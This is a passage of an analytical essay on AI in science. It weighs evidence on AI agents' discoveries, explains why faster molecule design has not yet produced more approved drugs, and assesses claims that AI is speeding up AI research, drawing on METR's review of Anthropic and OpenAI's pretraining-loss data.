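Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the agent made a real discovery. Records of the session show the agent examining the DNA directly and picking out the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This makes it unlikely that the agent simply recited something it had memorised, but training on related work may still have made the model more likely to treat such repeats as important. One good test would be to give the same prompt and data to a model trained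 before Mestre wrote his drafts.

If Mestre is right, the result is less novel but more likely to be correct, since two groups would have found the same pattern separately. His work is still unpublished, so outsiders can't compare it with the agents' result. The dated chats that raised the suspicion could also help him prove when he had the finding. The pattern doesn't seem to have been in print already, and the agents couldn't have found an unpublished thesis through a literature search.

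#### How autonomous was it?

Anthropic says its people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, but that leaves out some important choices. Yoon and colleagues say they chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, which was a sensible choice because ones found earlier had led to useful tools. People also built the software in which the agents ran, and presumably decided which of the 20 reports to follow up with an experiment. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

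In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) object more generally that talk of "AI scientists" hides the people who collect data, build equipment and run experiments. They also argue that current AI can search within a well-defined problem but can't recognise anomalous results or decide which questions matter. The first half of that argument fits every case here, but the second half now looks too strong because an agent in the ART search picked out an anomaly that nobody had told it to look for. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London made a similar point to CNN, but added that getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge is "where most of the work lives".

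### Protein binders tested by outside laboratories

Anthropic's protein designs from August 2026 received less attention than the DNA repeats but are better confirmed. The company gave Claude a long prompt asking it to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic reported that some of the best designs bound several times more tightly than anything previously published for their targets.

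Adaptyv and Anthropic also released the protein sequences and measurements, so any laboratory can make the same proteins and check the results. Adaptyv isn't fully independent, since it worked with Anthropic on the release and sells this kind of testing, but its assessment is much better than a company's assessment of its own work.

Specialised software had already made binder design fairly routine, but a general-purpose model can now run the process, which could let a biologist without design experience design binders. A binder is only the first step towards a drug.

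### Controlled tests of agents

A controlled test holds the model fixed and changes one thing at a time, such as the tools or data the agent can use. Two tests from 2026 did this for drug discovery.

Wang (2026), in *AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence*, asked three versions of an agent, all using the same Claude model, to judge whether 13 potential drug programmes were worth pursuing. The first had only web search, the second also had public databases and a detailed method for scoring drugs, and the third also had a private database sold by Noah AI, where Wang works.

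| Measure | Web search only | With public tools and method | With private database too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known rival drugs found | 25% | 38% | 96% |
| Recommendation in the right range | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Quality of the report, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

Wang concludes that the data available to an agent limit how good its decisions can be. The first row is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Wang's answer key came largely from the same commercial data that the third version could search. Finding 96% of the drugs in the answer key therefore partly reflects the agent's ability to look things up.

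The second row shows that the private database more than doubled the number of rivals the agent found but didn't make the recommendation right any more often. The gain from 80% to 89% is also too small to be sure of. With about 30 runs per version, its 95% interval is roughly −9 to +27 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs covered only 13 drug programmes. Wang prefers a score that multiplies report quality by the share of rivals found. This gives the third version 7.4 and the second 2.6, but most of that gap comes from the multiplication.

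Müller, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Fármaco*, tested an agent that plans and runs computer calculations for drug design. On 22 tasks, they compared it with its underlying model calling the tools directly and with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Each system did every task three times, for 198 runs, and another AI model graded the results. The specialised agent had the highest average score and used less text than the others, but calling the tools directly was cheaper and faster.

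All three systems used the same underlying model, so the grader had no obvious reason to favour one for its writing style. But Müller and colleagues chose the tasks, all of which were computational. In a separate comparison with a project led by experts, the agent proposed different molecules with similar docking scores, but nobody made those molecules. In the CACHE challenges, most molecules selected by computational methods did not bind when tested, so similar docking scores are weak evidence that the agent matched the experts.

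Neither test measured whether scientists make more or better discoveries with an agent than without one. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning similar problems to teams with and without agents, then having an outside laboratory test the results without knowing which team they came from.

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 biology data problems, also provides some evidence about the reliability of AI models. Human experts couldn't reliably solve some of the problems. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports that on the problems people could solve, the best models usually got the answer in all five attempts or in none. On the harder ones, a much larger share of the correct answers came from problems the models solved only once or twice in five attempts.

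An unreliable agent can still produce impressive discoveries. If it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$), but someone has to work out which answer is right. Checking a row of DNA repeats takes minutes once an agent has pointed to it, and a laboratory can test a protein binder in weeks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. But finding the right one of five ideas for treating macular degeneration could take five clinical trials.

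## Why has faster molecule design not yet produced more medicines?

The main reason is that Phase II failures and long trials hold back new medicines more than a shortage of molecules does, and AI has so far been used mostly before trials begin. It's also too soon to expect much from recent software, since a drug designed in 2023 would normally still be in trials.

The best-known version of this argument is an August 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, in which a team led by Andreas Bender and including Scannell called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, gives another co-author's account of the review. The phrase describes the evidence, so AI may still have helped in ways that trials haven't had time to show.

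### Where would an improvement be worth most?

Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across drug development. They found that a better success rate in trials, especially around Phase II, was worth the most. According to This Week in Cheminformatics, their work builds on a cost model that Bender published with Isidro Cortés-Ciriano in 2021. Szalay used the 2021 model to estimate that a 20% improvement at every stage, such as a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 24%, would save slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

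The industry's success rates for 2006–2015 show why Phase II matters so much. The table shows the effect of cutting failures by a fifth in one phase at a time, with failure rates in the other phases unchanged.

| Phase with a fifth fewer failures | Success rate in that phase | Chance of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% |
| Phase I | 63.2% → 70.6% | 10.7% |
| Phase II | 30.7% → 44.6% | 14.0% |
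| Phase III and review | 49.6% → 59.7% | 11.6% |

Reducing failures would help most in Phase II because it has the highest failure rate. If a fifth fewer drugs failed there, a company would need to start about seven drugs in Phase I for each approval, instead of ten.

Most AI work is on finding ligands, because that is where researchers have plenty of labelled data. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, with most of the focus also on areas such as molecule design.

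The streetlight comparison is a little unfair, because the cost model shows how much a 20% improvement in each phase would be worth but not how hard it would be to achieve. If AI can make it far cheaper to find a molecule but can't yet reduce Phase II failures at all, it makes sense to work on molecules, though we shouldn't expect many more approvals as a result.

### A million ligands and a few thousand drugs

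The public databases ChEMBL and PubChem contain more than a million bioactive ligands, while companies have marketed only a few thousand drugs. Bender and colleagues use this contrast to show that finding a ligand isn't the same as finding a drug, since a drug has to do more than bind to its target.

The ratio shows that most of the training data describe ligands that never became drugs. A model that learns from a million ligands can therefore become extremely good at producing more of them without getting any better at producing drugs. The ratio is not a failure rate, though, because chemists never intended to sell most of the variants they made.

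Data on a molecule's other properties are scattered. This Week in Cheminformatics reports that four commonly used datasets on how the body absorbs and processes drugs share only 0.1% of their compounds. A model can learn about absorption from one group of molecules and breakdown from another, but it will have hardly any examples where both are known, even though a drug needs both properties at once. Measurements also depend on the cell type, the dose and sometimes the laboratory, so researchers can't simply pool them.

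Flaws in the molecules themselves used to cause many drug failures. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, published by the drug company insitro, cites an analysis in which poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000. The share fell because companies had started testing for these problems early. Santoro (2026) therefore goes too far in writing that the search for molecules "was never the costly, failure-prone part" of making a medicine.

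That success is encouraging for AI, which predicts such properties fairly well. It is also a warning, because companies fixed a major cause of failure and still got fewer drugs for their money, continuing the trend known as Eroom's law. Failures from lack of efficacy didn't become less common over the same period.

Bender and colleagues also distinguish between validating a model and validating the process that uses it. Two models can have the same average accuracy although one is good at spotting the few best compounds and the other at rejecting toxic ones, and which is better depends on the project. Even a very accurate model doesn't help a project if the chemists would have made the same compound without it, and most published benchmarks don't test for this.

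### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a laboratory or computer measurement predicts what happens in patients. Scannell and Jim Bosley made it central to the productivity debate in their 2016 paper *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They treated drug discovery as a series of choices, each based on a test that is only partly correlated with benefit to patients, and calculated that raising this correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

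A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose every candidate has a true value, meaning how much it would help patients, and a score on some test. Both follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation between them is $r$. A company tests $N$ candidates and takes the highest scorer into trials. On average a candidate's true value is $r$ times its score, so

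$$E[\text{true value of the top scorer}] = r \times E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)],$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.38 for 100,000. It grows very slowly because extreme scores are so rare.

Suppose also that a drug needs a true value of at least 2 to work in patients. Only about 2% of candidates are that good.

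| Correlation ($r$) | Candidates tested | Expected true value of the top scorer | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 1.75 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.94 | 47% |

Testing 100 times as many candidates helps a good deal, but raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 helps more. If the correlation stayed at 0.4, the company would have to test 1,000 times as many candidates to get the same benefit.

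The table overstates the benefit of having many candidates because it assumes that the candidates are independent. If a generative model designs 100,000 molecules for one target and the target has nothing to do with the disease, all of them will fail. The correlation may also be weaker among the top scorers, because some score well only through a quirk of the test. However, companies can do better than the table suggests because they use several tests in sequence and can put more than one candidate into trials.

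Nobody knows $r$ for most of the tests in use. To measure it, researchers would need patient results for a wide range of candidates, including ones that scored badly, which companies don't test in people.

Some tests are clearly poor, though. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's disease, so researchers alter their genes to imitate it. Deep Phenotype cites a 2025 study in which the two most widely used mouse models reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients. A better model raised this to 42%. An AI system that learns from such mice may find drugs that cure the mice but don't help patients. Jack Scannell makes much the same point in Decoding Bio's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, where he says that feeding AI with data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

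AI could also increase $r$, if a model predicted patients' responses better than tests in mice do. That would be far more useful than another million ligands.

### How much time can AI save?

Suppose a drug takes five years to reach its first trial and seven years to get through trials. (Deep Phenotype cites an average of 80.8 months, or just under seven years, from the first human dose to the application for approval.) If AI makes the early work $k$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

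$$\frac{5 + 7}{5/k + 7}.$$

Doubling the speed of the early work makes the whole process 1.26 times faster, and a tenfold increase makes it 1.6 times faster. Even if discovery were instant, a drug would still need seven years of trials, so the twelve-year process could become at most about 1.7 times faster. With IQVIA's more recent figure of ten years from first human dose to approval, that limit falls to 1.5.

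Faster discovery makes drugs available sooner, but doesn't by itself increase the number produced each year. If a company starts ten programmes a year and one in ten succeeds, it will end up with one new drug a year whether each takes twelve years or seven. Instant discovery would make each drug available five years earlier, which would matter enormously to patients who are ill now. But to get more drugs each year, the company would have to start more programmes or fail less often. It could use its savings from discovery to run extra trials, though trials are so expensive that the savings might not pay for many.

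AI could also speed up the trials. Deep Phenotype estimates how much AI could shorten the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching the drug.

| Part of the process | Months | Months AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Treating patients and following them | 54 | 0 |
| Opening sites, some of the recruitment, handling data | 26 | 10.4–15.6 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal work before trials | 12 | 1.2–3.0 |
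| Total | 108 | 11.6–18.6 (11–17%) |

Software vendors often claim 30–50%, but according to Deep Phenotype these claims mostly describe the second row. The estimate depends heavily on Deep Phenotype's stated assumptions. If following patients took 40% of the total instead of 50%, AI could remove 15–23%. The two zeros are also debatable, since regulators can change how long they take and a good early sign of benefit could shorten the follow-up.

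### Slow feedback and crowded targets

Deep Phenotype's figures come from the notes to *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, an August 2026 essay by Daphne Koller, the machine learning researcher who founded insitro. She divides the work into three tasks: finding what drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting that drug to the right patients. AI has made the most visible progress on the second task. In her view, the industry is getting good at making drugs, but often for the wrong targets.

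Koller's explanation is that feedback from trials is slow. AI systems improve quickly when they can try something, see at once whether it worked, and try again. A programmer's compiler reports errors in seconds, and a laboratory can measure binding in days or weeks. A trial takes years and costs millions, and more computing can't make Alzheimer's disease progress faster to reveal whether a drug slowed it. This explanation fits the record well. AI did best at predicting protein shapes and designing binders, where it had plenty of examples and quick checks, and has shown the least progress in Phase II trials.

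Even a drug aimed at the right target can fail to help patients if too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or the trial is badly designed. Deep Phenotype cites a study of large late-stage trials in which 54% of 640 drugs failed. Lack of efficacy caused 57% of the failures, safety 17%, and commercial or funding problems 22%. But nobody has measured how many of the efficacy failures came from wrong targets, poor tissue exposure or bad trial design. If poor tissue exposure caused a lot of them, better molecules could prevent some Phase II failures.

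Koller also argues that biologists haven't measured enough for AI to work out which targets matter. Deep Phenotype counts roughly ten million possible experiments that each switch off one gene in one type of cell, based on about 19,400 human genes and a few hundred cell types. It estimates that existing measurements fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

That may be too pessimistic. One of the datasets it lists, X-Atlas/Pisces, used a genome-wide method in 16 kinds of cell. If it covered every gene in all 16, it would contain about 300,000 of the ten million combinations, and the gap would be closer to thirtyfold. Companies could close that gap within a few years. They would still be far from covering pairs of genes, different doses or diseased tissue. They would also still have to find out how changes in a cell relate to changes in a patient.

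Companies are also concentrating on proven targets. The consultancy L.E.K. found that the number of active drug programmes worldwide nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024, from about 11,000 to 21,000. Over roughly the same period, the number of new targets entering the pipeline fell from around 100 a year to 30. Just 37 targets accounted for a quarter of all drug-target pairings. A proven target makes success more likely, as it did for zasocitinib, but the fiftieth drug for a target adds much less to medicine than the first.

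Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, since insitro sells its ability to find targets. The company has raised about $800 million and, after eight years, has no clinical proof that its approach works, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026). Its first drug has not yet reached human trials. Koller has refused to buy a more advanced drug from elsewhere, because its success wouldn't show that insitro can find targets. That standard is admirably strict, but it leaves her account of the problem much better supported so far than her solution.

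### Will more candidates clog up the trials?

Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor at Atlas Venture who believes in AI drug discovery, expects it to make the industry's productivity worse before it gets better. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) describes Booth's October 2026 essay on what he calls "drug abundance". AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company. But the models work best on targets and chemistry similar to those in their training data, so new candidates cluster in areas that already have many. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets.

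These candidates all need toxicity tests, manufacturing and patients. Patients are the hardest to get, because spending more money doesn't increase the number of people with a particular disease. If 100 companies want to test similar drugs for the same disease, they will compete for the same hospitals, and many trials will run late or never enroll enough patients. Booth expects this to last three to five years.

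Booth compares it with the aftermath of the Human Genome Project. *The Fruits of Genomics: Drug Pipelines Face Indigestion until the New Biology Ripens*, a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, predicted that a flood of unproven targets would raise costs and failure rates. Productivity did keep falling for most of the following decade, but genetic evidence is now one of the best guides to which targets will work. The comparison therefore supports both Booth's short-term pessimism and his long-term optimism.

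a16z's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that the number of candidates has roughly doubled while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. This looks like proof of a bottleneck, but a drug that entered the pipeline in 2020 wouldn't normally be approved until about 2030. The figures also compare a worldwide pipeline with approvals in one country. If approvals are still flat in the early 2030s, the argument will be much stronger.

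Having more candidates can help even if the number of trials can't grow, because companies can be more selective about which drugs they test. Patients benefit if the best of 100 similar drugs is the one tested. How much they benefit depends on how well companies can identify that drug before the trial, which again depends on predictive validity.

### What could raise the Phase II success rate?

Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by a biotechnology investor, agrees that the rising cost of clinical development is the main cause of Eroom's law, but still argues that AI will help make more and better drugs. To do that, AI would have to improve the choice of targets, patients or trials.

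There is good evidence that Phase II and III success rates can rise a lot. Between 2005 and 2010, 4% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates got from selection to the end of Phase III. The company then demanded better evidence about the target, how much drug reached the tissue, and which patients to treat. In 2012–2016, the success rate was 19%. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed, but a nearly fivefold rise is hard to dismiss. AstraZeneca achieved it mainly by making better decisions, which AI is supposed to help with.

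#### Better targets

Some people are born with a variant that makes a gene less active. If they rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein has a good chance of preventing or treating it, because the variant acts like a mild, lifelong dose of the drug. Deep Phenotype cites a 2024 study by Minikel and colleagues, who found that programmes with genetic evidence for their target were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene.

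Suppose a company has genetic evidence for 10% of its programmes and raises this to 50%. Its success rate would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2.6 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.1 \times 2.6 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 1.55.$$

This is more than the gain from preventing a fifth of all Phase II failures. But the estimate optimistically assumes that the additional targets would be as good as the ones companies have already found. It also assumes that the evidence itself explains the difference, though genetically simple diseases may just be easier to treat.

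AI could help researchers find better drug targets. A genetic variant linked to a disease often lies outside any gene, so researchers have to work out which gene it affects and in which cells. Greka (2026) argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that the key is to predict how human cells respond to any disease-causing change. So far, models that attempt this have often done no better than simple arithmetic. Drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence supports their target, but most of that evidence came from ordinary genetics. No trial has yet shown that AI can find such targets more reliably than geneticists do.

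#### Better biomarkers and patient selection

Drug programmes that use biomarkers to select patients succeed nearly twice as often as others, and a biomarker can also give an early sign that a drug is working. AI hasn't added much to the use of biomarkers yet. Szalay reports that companies have had little success training models on old trial data to find biomarkers that the original researchers missed.

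Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, says progress is slow because managers won't stop a programme over an early signal until they know it predicts what happens to patients later. Researchers can show this only by measuring both the signal and the outcome over many trials. Regulators demand still more evidence before they accept a biomarker as an endpoint. Scannell has pointed out that a company that proves a biomarker's worth may help its competitors as much as itself. Charities and governments may therefore have to pay for much of this work.

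AI has had one notable late-stage success in tailoring treatment to patients. Moderna and Merck use software to choose which mutations in a patient's tumour to target, then make a vaccine, intismeran autogene, for that patient. Primack and Rychlewski call the vaccine's Phase III trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. The companies have announced that the vaccine, given with Merck's existing drug Keytruda, met the trial's endpoints for keeping patients free of recurrence. Choosing mutations for every patient would be impractical without software. But the trial tested the whole treatment, so it doesn't show how much better the software's choices were than those of a simpler rule.

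#### Fewer doomed trials

Companies also use AI to predict which trials will fail. In July 2026, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, Novartis's drug for a rare muscle disease, and predicted no significant benefit. The real trial missed its goal in September. According to Beasley, BioinvestGPT had given Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five out of six were correct.

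Sharing predictions in advance makes this much better evidence than most company claims, but six trials are very few. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from 44% to 97%. A few dozen more predictions would settle whether the method works. If it does, it could be extremely valuable even without improving any drug, because it would save some of the roughly $140 billion a year that the industry spends on trials, where most drugs fail.

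Other proposals would make trials smaller. Singhera and colleagues discuss synthetic control arms, in which researchers use data from earlier patients in place of some or all of the placebo group. The method works best when doctors have recorded past cases consistently, but Singhera and colleagues note that cancer data are spread across many databases that researchers often can't combine.

#### Faster regulators

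Regulators can shorten trials without AI. The Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Its developers overlapped the trial phases and recruited more than 40,000 people, and the virus was so common that they had an answer within months. Trials for slow diseases would take longer, but much of the waiting between phases could be shortened for other drugs too. In the autumn of 2026, US health regulators announced several initiatives to speed up trials. These haven't had time to produce results, but an official told Beasley that they could open a path for predictive AI.

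Shorter trials would also make faster discovery much more useful. In the twelve-year example, halving the seven years of trials would make the whole process about 1.4 times faster, and instant discovery would make it about 1.7 times faster. Doing both would make it about 3.4 times faster, because only three and a half years would remain.

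## Does the drug record apply to AI that improves AI?

The drug record applies only in part to AI that improves AI. Drug researchers wait years to learn whether a treatment works, while AI researchers can test most ideas in days, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. But the drug record is still a useful warning that quick tests can mislead.

### Drugs, AI and mathematics compared

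Shaywitz argues that AI does best with plenty of relevant observations, a clearly specified goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Drug research mostly lacks these conditions. Mathematics has nearly ideal feedback, because a computer can check a proof. AI research falls somewhere in between.

| | Drugs | AI research | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Weeks for a binding test, years for a trial | Seconds for a code test, days for a small training run, months for the largest | Usually minutes or hours to check a finished formal proof |
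| Cost per experiment | Small for a binding test, millions of dollars for a trial | From a few dollars to roughly $100 million | Mostly the cost of finding the proof |
| How well the early measure predicts the final goal | Often poorly | Well for some benchmarks, less well for usefulness | Almost perfectly, if the goal is a correct proof |
| Physical or human trials | Compulsory | Mostly optional | None |

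The $100 million is a rough estimate of the cost of a large training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to do $10^{26}$ calculations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

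AI researchers rarely need to spend that much to test an idea, because they can try it on a smaller model first. A run a thousandth of the size would cost about $140,000, and its results often predict fairly well what will happen at full scale. Drug researchers have no equivalent, because results in mice don't predict results in people as well.

Two results from 2026 show how far AI can get when its work is easy to check. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since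 the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't have to wait for a patient's disease to progress. Both results fit Koller's view that slow feedback has held AI back in drug trials.

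AI research also has an advantage that the table leaves out. A better AI model can help build the next one, but a new psoriasis pill doesn't help anyone discover drugs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI-accelerated research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

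The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

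Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. They also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

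Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can see reasonable support for the claim that progress sped up, but has to rely on METR's judgement that AI was the main cause.

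Companies that are raising money usually have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, but Anthropic also had a reason to be cautious, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

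#### Could better training explain it instead?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have received the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

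Other data make this plausible. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures. It got the best fit when it gave reasoning models their own trend, two to three times as steep as that of other models. METR also accepts that something other than AI assistance contributed to the change in late 2025.

A one-off improvement in training should raise the pace once and leave it there. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants get better. One year of noisy scores can't distinguish these explanations well, and the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation.

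### How much of the work does Claude do?

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

These figures measure how much code Claude writes, not its value. If code output rose 45-fold while models improved only about twice as fast, either writing code wasn't the main limit on progress or much of the extra code adds little. Probably both are true. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Similarly, ligands became much easier for drug companies to find, without a matching rise in new drugs.

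Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more useful measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't inspect the work those models rated.

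Even if the estimate is right, AI was doing well under half of the work, so R&D wasn't yet automated. The estimate also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

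Randomised trials would be the best way to measure the gain, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by METR. In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. In the second, which began that August, so many programmers refused to work without AI that METR no longer trusted the results. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the data would tend to understate the gain. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

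The first trial tested tools that were nearly two years old by December 2026, so it's poor evidence about current ones. But it's still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its score is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gave to "chocolate". Over a whole text of $N$ tokens,

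$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token ($e^{-0.99}$), and 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

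In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

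The exact multiple is uncertain because few models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI measured the loss on a small private sample of its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also left out how much compute each model took to train, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better ideas and how much from bigger runs.

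A large fall in loss doesn't prove that AI caused it, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then caught up on scale, which would explain why its loss was almost flat for so long and then fell so sharply. Anthropic's loss had kept falling all along, and its fall sped up less clearly in 2026. The backlog explains the size of the fall in OpenAI's loss at least as well as AI assistance does.

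Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the examples from his post:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
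|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. The 2026 data has a similar gap between measures, as Techkoll reports that two indexes of AI capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, did not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss.

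AI progress probably sped up in 2025 and 2026, and it is fairly likely that AI assistance is now one of the causes. There isn't enough public evidence to determine how much it contributes.

### When would progress feed on itself?

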